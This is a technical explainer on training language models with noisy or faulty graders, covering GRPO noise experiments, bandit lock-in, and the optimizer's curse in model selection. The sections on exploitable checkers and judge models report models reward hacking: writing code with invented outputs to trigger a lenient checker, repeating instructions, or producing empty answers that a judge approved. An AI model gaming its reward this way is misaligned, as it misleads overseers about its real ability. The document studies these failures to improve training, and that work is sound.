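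Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the noise reversed the grades on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory for uniform errors predicts only slower learning. The model may be part of the reason. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP with a clean grader, its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end, averaged over two runs. With grades reversed for 10% of groups, a single run ended at 0.542. Since the model is hard to train stably even with correct rewards, its collapse with noisy ones is weak evidence about the effects of noise.

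Other experiments found much larger losses from moderate noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, whose corrections the previous section described, also trained five small models with uncorrected noise on individual answers. It used Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder problems). The table compares three of these runs with the two coding experiments, all at a J of 0.7.

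| Experiment | Model and task | Noise applied to | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole groups | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| *Rate or Fate?* | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Single answers | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Single answers | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Single answers | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Single answers | 52.2 | 39.5 |

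Noise with the same J lowered scores by between half a point and almost thirteen points. Noise on whole groups does less harm, as the all-correct example showed, but the bottom four rows all have noise on single answers.

Training length explains some of the rest. If noise mainly slows learning, the drop in accuracy depends on when training stops. Scores on MBPP had nearly levelled off by the last evaluations, so a slower run had time to catch up. In *Rate or Fate?*, the noisy runs were still improving when training ended, so their slower learning left them with lower accuracy.

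The KL penalty lowers the accuracy at which training settles, as the previous section explained. The mathematics runs also had no clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noisy training by about six points, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the training method.

Those settings do not explain why the models in the mathematics experiments differ so much. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on MATH and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Some of the gap could be chance. On GSM8K with light noise, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. This five-point advantage may well be a difference between runs, because the correction is meant to recover the clean update on average and it adds variance. The paper suggests instead that the correction improves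 generalization.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

All these experiments introduced errors at random, regardless of the answer's content. Egashira and colleagues, who built the checker that accepted any output containing "python", compared random errors with errors that a model can learn to cause. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using a close variant of GRPO for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

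| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random false negatives hurt OLMo more than random false positives did, which fits the calculation for a model that already gets most answers right. For Qwen, false positives were slightly more harmful.

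The checker treated the two trigger words the same way, but they had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once every answer contained it, every answer scored 1, so rewards no longer differed within a group. Learning stopped, and accuracy stayed where it was. With "python", the model wrote code with a made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic.

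To predict whether a trigger would become more or less common during training, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would have given the answers containing it. This average, which they call the conditional advantage, is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then did a separate training run for each of about 60 three-token trigger phrases.

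The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. When this phrase was the trigger, training levelled off at a true reward of 0.68, compared with about 0.9 with a clean checker. The phrase "reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. With this trigger, the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and the true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It died out during training, and the model reached a true reward of 0.89. A harmful trigger is dangerous mainly if the model already uses it often enough for the false rewards to outweigh the correct ones.

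This is also why the same faulty checker can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect.

The team also made the triggers unreliable. When the "python" rule fired only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was almost as fast as with a clean checker. When it fired 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse, but its accuracy started to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the level reached with a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute the failure to exploit the half-firing trigger to its low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so it is the same however often the rule fires.

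A more likely reason is that the model's arithmetic improved until honest attempts earned more reward than the trigger did. Made-up answers containing the trigger word averaged a reward of about 0.5. Honest attempts earned less than that at the start, when the model was right about 20% of the time, and more once it was right more than half the time. Honest arithmetic can never earn more than a trigger that always works, which earns 1.0.

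The average error rate did not predict the damage. When a checker accepted any wrong answer within a certain distance of the right one, training levelled off early. Accepting only the errors on one side of the right answer reduced the checker's mistakes at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The errors now pulled the model in one direction, towards overestimates or underestimates. Repeating the main experiments with three seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, gave the same pattern of delay, plateau or collapse for each type of error.

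A judge model can have such triggers even if no one planted them. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once with a four-billion-parameter judge and once with a 30-billion-parameter one. With the larger judge, the true score ended at 0.869, compared with 0.884 with the real tests. With the smaller judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

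Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller judge's passes were less often right. This looks like a model learning whatever the judge overrates, but it isn't proof, because there was only one run per judge and each judge graded a different model's programs.

### Ordinary tests that let wrong programs through

A weak test suite repeats its mistakes at every grading, but those mistakes may not have a trigger that works across problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how such errors affect training. Its author preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

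Two groups of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with five seeds per group. In one group, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both groups of models were then graded on new problems using the larger test sets.

The weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them did almost as well on new problems as the models trained on larger sets of tests. The latter were 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74, which is within the study's preset 1.5-point margin for counting a model as no worse. Results for two other small models were also within that margin.

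There were also fewer wrong programs among those rewarded than it first appeared. An audit found that about 48% (interval 36% to 61%) of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets were actually wrong. The others failed because of quirks in those test sets.

The remaining wrong programs did little damage, probably because they had nothing in common that the model could learn. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and training did not make them more frequent, even in a follow-up with twice as many steps. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually no help with another task, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

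The study also sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger sets. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded code. All the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find shortcuts that these did not.

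### What "robust to noise" covers

Real checker errors are partly correlated within a group of answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56) between the errors on eight answers to the same prompt by Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that correlation, eight answers carry as much information about the checker's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.69 for answers a checker has to parse, such as fractions, square roots and intervals, and close to zero when the only difficulty was stripping a unit or a percent sign.

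Shared errors of this kind differ from reversed groups because a checker that cannot parse a fraction rejects every correct answer written as one, but does not start accepting wrong answers. If the whole group fails, the model learns nothing from the prompt, however often it comes up. If one of eight correct answers uses a form that the checker can parse, it alone passes, and the update strongly favours that form. The tolerance for 20–30% reversed groups was therefore measured on a pattern that real checkers rarely produce. The fine-grained noise in the other experiments is closer to random crashes, and it caused losses ranging from almost nothing to 30.7 points.

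So training is robust to grading errors, at best, when the errors don't depend on the content of the answer, J is well above zero, and training is long enough to make up for the delay. The evidence comes mostly from models of up to nine billion parameters working on mathematics or short programs. It is also based on accuracy, which can miss changes in how the model answers.

Egashira and colleagues made one checker reject any correct answer that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula. Qwen still reached a final score of 85.2% and OLMo 93.0%, each within half a point of clean training, but both models had first learned to stop using the marker. A time limit that sometimes fails slow, correct programs is the same type of error. A model trained under it could learn to avoid slower methods and still solve as many problems as before, so its accuracy score would not show the change.

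## How learning can lock in an early lucky result

If a grader's errors fall evenly on all answers, the better approach still scores higher on average. But each training update uses only a few graded answers, and the updated model generates the next ones, so early luck also affects which answers get graded later.

The simplest setting that shows this is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Here the arms are the two approaches from the uniform noise example. With grading errors included, programs written with approach A pass 50% of the time and those written with approach B pass 42.5% of the time.

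The policy keeps a score θ for each arm and samples each arm with a probability π proportional to e^θ. The update is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero, which Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write out for this case. After a reward r, the sampled arm's score rises by α(1 − π)r, and every other arm's score falls by απr, where π is that arm's own probability. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so only passes change the policy. With a step size α of 1, a run might start like this:

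| Attempt | Approach sampled | Verdict | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50.0% |
| 1 | B | Pass | 26.9% |
| 2 | B | Fail | 26.9% |
| 3 | B | Pass | 17.7% |
| 4 | B | Pass | 13.1% |
| 5 | A | Fail | 13.1% |
| 6 | A | Pass | 46.2% |

B passed three times out of four, which was lucky because it usually passes less than half the time. A lost most of its probability before the learner first tried it. A's first pass then restored almost all of that probability, because a pass changes the scores more when the approach was unlikely to be chosen.

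This compensation is exact on average. If p is the probability of A, the gap between the two scores moves in A's favour by 2α × p(1 − p) × 0.075 per attempt on average, where 0.075 is the difference in pass rates. The pull towards A never reverses, but it is 25 times weaker when p is 1% than when it is 50%. (If the pass rates were equal, there would be no pull at all, and luck alone would move the policy.)

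The first pass comes from B in 46% of runs. With a step size of 5, that pass cuts the probability of sampling A from 50% to 0.7%. One pass from A would reverse the drop, but the learner has to sample A first, and each further pass from B makes that slightly less likely. The chance that A still has no pass is about 67% after 1,000 more attempts and 51% after 10,000.

### Which learning rules reach the best arm

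The learner in this example does eventually find A. Mei and Zhong's team proved that under this rule an arm's probability can't fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of attempts, so the learner samples every arm infinitely often. With a small enough constant step size, the policy converges to the best arm with probability one, even with noisy rewards.

*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. Its simulations show that convergence can still take more than a million attempts. They used four arms with average rewards from −0.4 to 0.2, with ten runs of a million attempts at each step size. All runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best arm at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

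Other learning rules have no such guarantee. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied how quickly a rule commits to an arm when the learner keeps sampling only that arm. Suppose the probability of trying any other arm falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The chance of not trying another arm in n pulls is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. If the probability instead halves with each pull, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the chance of never trying another arm is 29%.

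Plain policy gradient is of the first kind. Natural policy gradient, a variant that makes faster progress when given the exact average rewards, is of the second. In a bandit, it divides the reward by the probability of the sampled arm, so a rare arm gets a very large push when sampled. The paper proves that a rule that commits equally fast to the best arm and to some worse arm can be certain to reach the best arm only if its error never shrinks faster than 1/t. Otherwise, it will sometimes fail to reach the best arm.

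The proofs assume rewards without noise, so the luck comes entirely from which arms the learner happens to try. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The learner used natural policy gradient with a baseline of −1. Relative to that baseline, even the worse arm's reward is +1, so each time the learner picks that arm, it becomes more likely to pick it again. Out of 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended on the worse arm.

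Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because sampling the worse arm then lowers its probability. Chung and colleagues showed that choosing a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, as people usually do, can be a mistake. With three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the lowest variance can fall below 0.7. Sampling the second-best arm then raises its probability, and some runs settle on it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives noisier updates but always leads to the best arm.

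GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which estimates the current policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that using the exact average as a baseline lets natural policy gradient reach the best arm when rewards have no noise. The mean of eight graded answers is a rough estimate of that average, and on hard prompts the mean is usually close to zero.

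### How an early lead can grow

With two arms, the average update always favours the better one, but this can change when there are also many bad arms. Suppose the model uses approach A in 5% of its programs, approach B in 15%, and bad approaches that pass 5% of the time in the other 80%. The average pass rate is then 12.9%, and both A and B are well above it.

Under the plain rule, an arm's score rises on average by α × (its probability) × (its pass rate minus the average). Before multiplying by α, that is 0.05 × 0.371 = 0.019 for A and 0.15 × 0.296 = 0.044 for B. B is worse, but its score rises more than twice as fast because the learner samples it three times as often. More accurate grading wouldn't help, since these are already the exact averages.

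Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved that early luck can decide which arm policy gradient settles on. When there are two nearly equal good arms among many bad ones, both good arms gain probability as the bad arms lose it, and a small random lead for either one compounds. By the time the bad arms are gone, one good arm has nearly all the probability. Unless the step size is about as small as the square of the gap between the good arms' average rewards, policy gradient in effect "picks a winner" at random.

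The analysis treats training as a continuous process and requires the number of bad arms to grow slowly with the length of the run. In the accompanying simulations with only three arms, the problem did not seem to appear. A language model's prompts are probably closer to the case with many bad arms, because there are far more ways to write a wrong program than a right one.

### Why hard tasks are most exposed

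Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a hard prompt are correct, and the grader passes all the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader passes 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong even though J is 0.98. If half the model's answers were correct, only about 2% of the answers rewarded by the same grader would be wrong.

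On this hard prompt, about 79% of groups of eight have no passing answer, so they lead to no update. Another 19% have exactly one, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38. In two out of three of these groups, the passing answer is wrong.

Later grading can correct this mistake, because a wrong approach that passed by luck will fail 98% of the time when the model uses it again. But a failure lowers the approach's probability only if another answer in the group passes. If all eight answers use the wrong approach and one passes by luck, the pushes on the approach cancel out, because seven pushes of −0.38 offset one of +2.65. As the model uses the lucky approach more often, it gets fewer useful comparisons with other approaches.

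Grading also can't correct a low estimate of an approach that the model no longer uses. If a prompt comes up ten times in training, the model writes 80 answers to it. An approach with a probability of 1% has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in those answers, but at 0.1% the chance is only 8%. Once an approach is that rare, even a perfect grader would make little difference. Training on other prompts might make the approach more likely again, since all prompts share the same parameters. The bandit proofs don't cover shared parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to arms that share parameters linearly, under conditions on the arms' features, but a language model is far more complicated.

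Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in language models trained against a judge model that sometimes approved empty answers. Five of ten runs that differed only in random seed collapsed on a mathematics benchmark, mostly into writing nothing, and the habit was locked in within about 170 steps. The judge's mistake was repeatable, so luck determined only in which runs the model found it.

They also report on training that used the group's most common answer as the answer key, which rewarded whatever the model already tended to say. The three models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, so an ordinary accuracy score would have missed the loss.

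### The hot stove effect

A learner can also give up too early on an option that started badly. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.6. The learner tries the risky option first and keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is at least 0.5. If the first draw is 0, the learner switches to the safe option and collects no more data that could correct its low estimate of the risky one. A later losing streak can have the same effect. The learner abandons the better option two times out of three.

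The errors are lopsided because the learner keeps sampling an option that it overrates, and so discovers the mistake, but stops sampling one that it underrates. Options with variable payoffs are affected most, since they are the most likely to start badly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias arises even if a bad impression only makes the learner sample an option less often. In the paper's example, a product with bad early reviews sells less and so gets fewer new reviews that could correct them.

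Which tendency dominates depends on how the learner uses the rewards. If it keeps an estimate for each option and picks the highest, further sampling corrects lucky starts while unlucky ones persist, so the hot stove effect dominates. Policy gradient keeps only a probability for each option. If its baseline is low, almost any option it samples becomes more likely, and early luck can lock in.

With GRPO, the kind of lock-in probably depends on the difficulty of the prompt. On a hard prompt where one of eight answers passes, the pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets only −0.38, so the main risk is that the model commits to a lucky answer. On an easy prompt where seven of eight pass, the single failure gets −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38. If an unusual but correct approach appears once in the group and fails by accident, it loses much of its probability at once and regains it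 only in small steps, when the model happens to use it again. These effects cancel on average, as long as the approach stays common enough for the model to keep sampling it.

### Smaller steps, entropy bonuses and larger groups

The most direct remedy is a smaller step size. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the plain rule on two arms that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 in 55% of draws and the other in 50%, so their average rewards differ by 0.1. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 runs at each step size that did worse than picking an arm at random every time.

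| Step size | After 5,000 attempts | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap (0.05) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Equal to the gap (0.1) | 2.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twice the gap (0.2) | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Five times the gap (0.5) | 19.9 | 17.6 | 15.5 |

More training removes most of the failures at small step sizes, but when the step size is five times the gap, four times as much training removes less than a quarter of them. Baudry and colleagues proved that, for two arms, a step size slightly below the gap makes the total loss grow only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Above the gap, the loss grows much faster in some cases. In the example with approaches A and B, their proof covers step sizes up to about 0.14, so both step sizes used there were far too large.

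The step-size limit is lower with more arms, though it is not clear by how much. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) guarantees good results for ordinary step-by-step training if the step size is roughly the smallest gap squared, divided by the largest gap, and smaller still for long runs. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing". *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves a milder limit, inversely proportional to the number of arms, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. The two results probably don't conflict, because Lattimore's bad case requires more arms as the run gets longer.

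All these limits depend on the gap between the two approaches, which nobody knows before training. Language model developers use one learning rate for all prompts, whether two approaches differ by one point or by fifty. Clipping caps how far a single update can go, but many updates in the same direction can still commit the model to one approach.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. This prevents it from committing completely to any arm, including the right one, as Chung and colleagues point out. For approaches A and B, the policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus of weight 0.05 uses A only 82% of the time. With a weight of 0.01, it uses A 99.9% of the time, but the bonus does much less to keep a neglected approach in use. In language models, the bonus usually applies to each token, so it may encourage varied wording without preserving different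 approaches.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare correct answer. If 1% of answers are correct, a group of eight contains at least one 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. A larger group also reduces the effect of a single lucky pass. A lone pass among 64 answers gets an advantage of +7.9, but after averaging over the group it contributes 0.12 to the update, compared with 0.33 in a group of eight. Two thirds of rewarded answers are still wrong, whatever the group size. The failures that Mei and Dai's team proved for natural policy gradient also remain possible with any fixed number of samples per update.

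Another approach is to separate sampling from the policy. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient finds the best arm, even with noisy rewards, if the learner samples every arm with some minimum probability and corrects the updates for the difference between the sampling probabilities and the policy. The minimum can shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. This is easy with ten arms, but a language model has no list of approaches to sample from, so developers would have to find another way to keep neglected ones in use.

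A developer can also train several times with different seeds and keep the best result. Even at the step size where 22% of Chung's runs ended on the worse arm, four independent runs would all fail only 0.2% of the time. But this works only if the developer can tell which run succeeded, and choosing by a noisy score adds its own bias.

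## Why the best-scoring model is often the luckiest

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during training, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and scores each on 500 test tasks. Their scores will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.4 points here. So the developer keeps the top checkpoint, which scored about 53.4%, but it will solve about 50% of the next 500 tasks.

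### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler assume that each option has a true value, which unlimited time and money would reveal, and that the estimates are unbiased, so the errors for any one option would average zero over many repetitions. If the manager always picks the highest estimate, the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate.

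Even when no individual model's score is biased upwards, the highest score tends to be too high, because a model with a lucky error is more likely to rank first.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that noise makes the highest score too high on average. Let W be the checkpoint with the highest score and B the one with the highest true success rate. W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true rate is no higher than B's, so W's error (its score minus its true rate) is at least as large as B's. B is the same checkpoint whatever the scores are, so its error averages zero, and W's error must average zero or more. W's average error is above zero whenever noise can sometimes put another checkpoint ahead of B. The proof doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve or to be equal for every checkpoint.

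The overstatement grows with the number of options. If all are equally good and their errors are independent, it averages 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. It shrinks if the options share their errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err together, it is too high only half the time and the average overstatement is zero. Scoring all checkpoints on the same tasks therefore helps, because an unusually easy set raises every score and gives no checkpoint an edge.

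### Inflated scores and wrong winners

A winning score that is too high doesn't necessarily mean the wrong candidate won. In the opening example, the winner's score is too high, but all ten checkpoints are equally good, so the developer loses nothing by keeping any of them.

Smith and Winkler calculated both effects for three options with evenly spaced true values. The table shows their results converted to the 500-task test, where the noise is 2.2 points.

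| True gap between neighbours | Best option wins | Winner's score is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | (all equal) | 1.9 points |
| 2.2 points | 73% | 1.2 points |
| 4.5 points | 92% | 0.5 points |
| 6.7 points | 98% | 0.2 points |

The last column uses Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), because a mistake in their simulation had made the original figures too small. The original value for the second row was less than half the correct one. With the corrected figures, the inflation is still noticeable even when the choice is usually right.

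Picking the wrong model becomes likely when some models have much noisier scores than others. Suppose one model truly solves 60% of tasks and has been scored on 10,000 of them, so its score is almost exactly 60. Nine other models truly solve 55%, but each has been scored on only 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Each of the nine has a 16% chance of scoring above 60. The chance that none of them does is 0.841⁹, or 21%, so a worse model has the top score 79% of the time. The best of the nine scores 62.4 on average, and choosing it over the first model lowers the true solve rate by five points.

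Good candidates may also be rare. Suppose one model out of ten is four points better than the rest, and the developer scores them all on 500 tasks. The better model gets the top score 61% of the time. If there is only one such model out of a hundred, it gets the top score only 26% of the time, because any of the 99 others could beat it by luck. Trying more models can make the winner less likely to be a good one, unless the extra models are about as good as the first ones.

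### How much scores vary from run to run

The size of the problem depends on the noise, which Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and sampling temperature on 500 tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The standard deviation of 1.5 points is less than the 2.2 points in the opening example because many tasks are not coin flips. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical run. It solved about 15.5% in all of five attempts and about 47% in none of them, so nearly two thirds of the tasks gave the same result every time and contributed little noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten equal agents would score about 2.3 points too high. This fits the data reasonably well. Another agent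 averaged 23.9% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and its best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above its average.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Hardware calculations still differ slightly from run to run, and one different word can alter what an agent does next. In one pair of attempts at a bug in the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, but then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

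The team calculates that, at the median noise level, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about nine runs per agent. A one-point difference requires 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts per agent on 500 tasks. Someone comparing many checkpoints will rarely run that many, so luck can easily decide the ranking of candidates a point or two apart.

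### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, an expectation formed before seeing the score. If true success rates follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise in the score has standard deviation e, the best estimate is

estimate = m + s² / (s² + e²) × (score − m)

This pulls every score towards m, and the noisier the score, the stronger the pull. In the example with one accurate score and nine noisy ones, if the prior has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 3, the accurate model's 60 hardly moves, while a noisy model's 63 shrinks to 57.1. A noisy model would need a score above 73 to overtake the accurate one. At least one of the nine does so about once in a thousand tries, compared with nearly four times in five when the scores aren't adjusted.

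The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 3, the developer would consider a true success rate of 65 quite plausible, and one of the worse models would still come out ahead 64% of the time. Ben-Haim objects that the method gives no source for these distributions.

The variance of the scores is the variance of the true success rates, s², plus the noise variance, so one way to estimate s² is to subtract the noise variance from the scores' variance. For the ten equal checkpoints, noise alone explains the spread, so the estimate of s would be close to zero and all ten scores would shrink to about 50%. With only ten scores, though, this estimate is rough.

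When all candidates have the same prior and equally noisy scores, shrinkage pulls every score toward the prior mean by the same proportion, so it lowers the winner's score without changing which candidate wins. The top scorer is still the best available choice, but the developer should expect it to perform worse than its raw score suggests.

### Scoring the winner again

A developer who has no good prior can score the winner on fresh tasks. That score is unbiased because it played no part in choosing the winner. In the example with the noisy models, suppose the developer retests the apparent winner on 100 new tasks and keeps it only if it scores above 60 again. A model that truly solves 55% passes this second test 16% of the time, so the chance of ending up with a worse model drops from 79% to about 13%. The fresh tasks work only once, because if the winner fails and the developer tests the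 runner-up on them, then the third-place model, they become part of the selection and the bias returns.

Splitting the data this way corrects the winner's score but does not find a better candidate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) addresses that problem for rules that assign treatments to people, such as therapies to patients. An optimizer finds the rule with the highest predicted benefit partly by exploiting prediction errors, so the benefit often fails to appear in a later test.

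The method takes the later test into account from the start. The test reweights data collected under an old rule. If the old rule gave each of two treatments to half the people and the new one always gives the first, the test doubles the weight of everyone who got the first treatment and discards the rest. The further the new rule departs from the old, the fewer people the test effectively uses and the noisier its result. The method therefore calculates the expected improvement and the expected z-score (the improvement divided by its standard error) for each rule. The rule with the highest expected z-score makes a small change to the old one, and the test is most likely to confirm that this change is an improvement. Choosing a rule with a larger expected improvement lowers the chance that the test will confirm any improvement.

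The theory assumes that the average outcome and variance of each treatment are known. In practice a model has to predict them, so prediction errors can still affect the choice. The same trade-off probably applies to training language models, though Bastani and colleagues do not discuss it. A modest improvement that a test can confirm may be a better choice than a larger apparent gain based on a few noisy scores.

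### Checkpoints, seeds and reward settings

Neighbouring checkpoints of a training run are usually similar in ability, which puts them near the top row of the table above, where noise mostly determines which one scores best. Averaging each checkpoint's score with those of its two neighbours would cut the noise by a factor of about 1.7, as long as the model changes little between them. Reporting the peak of a training curve has the same problem as reporting the best checkpoint, and some of the noise experiments described earlier report peak scores.

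Training with different seeds can produce models that really do differ. Suppose the true success rates of models from different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of four seeds scores 2.6 points above average. By the shrinkage formula, 64% of that lead, or about 1.7 points, is real, and the other 0.9 is test luck.

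As evidence about the training method, however, the whole 2.6 points is luck, because another run with the same method would give an average model. Testing the winner on fresh tasks, however many, would only confirm that the model is good. To find out whether the method is good, the developer has to train with new seeds. This matters when training with noisy rewards, where the seed can determine which habits the model picks up, and when judging the gains that some researchers have found with coin-flip rewards.

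Luck also affects the choice of reward settings. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a new reward and one version of the standard reward, and all 21 are equally good. With a noise of 1.5 points, the best new version will beat the standard one by 2.8 points on average. The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same number of tries, or if the team retrains and rescores the chosen setting. If some settings are noisier than others, selection also tends to favour the noisier ones. A reward that makes training unstable, so that some runs collapse and others do unusually well, can produce the best single run even if its average is worse.

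### Searches that keep their best solution

The bias can build up if a search starts each step from the best-scoring solution so far. *MAP-Elites*, an evolutionary algorithm popular in robotics, divides solutions into cells by how they behave, such as how much a walking robot uses each leg. It keeps the best-scoring solution found in each cell, called the elite, and creates new solutions by making small changes to elites.

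Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, explain that a poor solution with one lucky evaluation can stay in its cell because no later solution beats its score. Suppose 100 equally good solutions have competed for a cell. The survivor's score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so a new solution that is truly better by one standard deviation has only about an 8% chance of replacing it. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) likewise reports that keeping lucky elites leads to collections that perform below their potential.

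The simplest remedy is to evaluate every solution many times and use the average. Halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations, and *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) notes that this slows the search. A variant uses fewer evaluations by concentrating them on the strongest candidates. To replace an elite, a newcomer must still be ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had, and each time a newcomer loses, the algorithm evaluates the elite again.

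Flageat and Cully instead let each cell hold up to 50 solutions. A new solution always enters, and once the cell is full, it replaces a random one regardless of score. Solutions with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but one good score can't keep a solution in the cell forever. A truly good solution produces more good near-copies of itself, which gradually fill the cell. On three tasks with added noise, including a simulated six-legged robot, this approach needed fewer evaluations than the alternatives. It was also much more resistant to noise in the measured behaviour and about as good at finding high scores.

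### AI agents that keep lucky improvements

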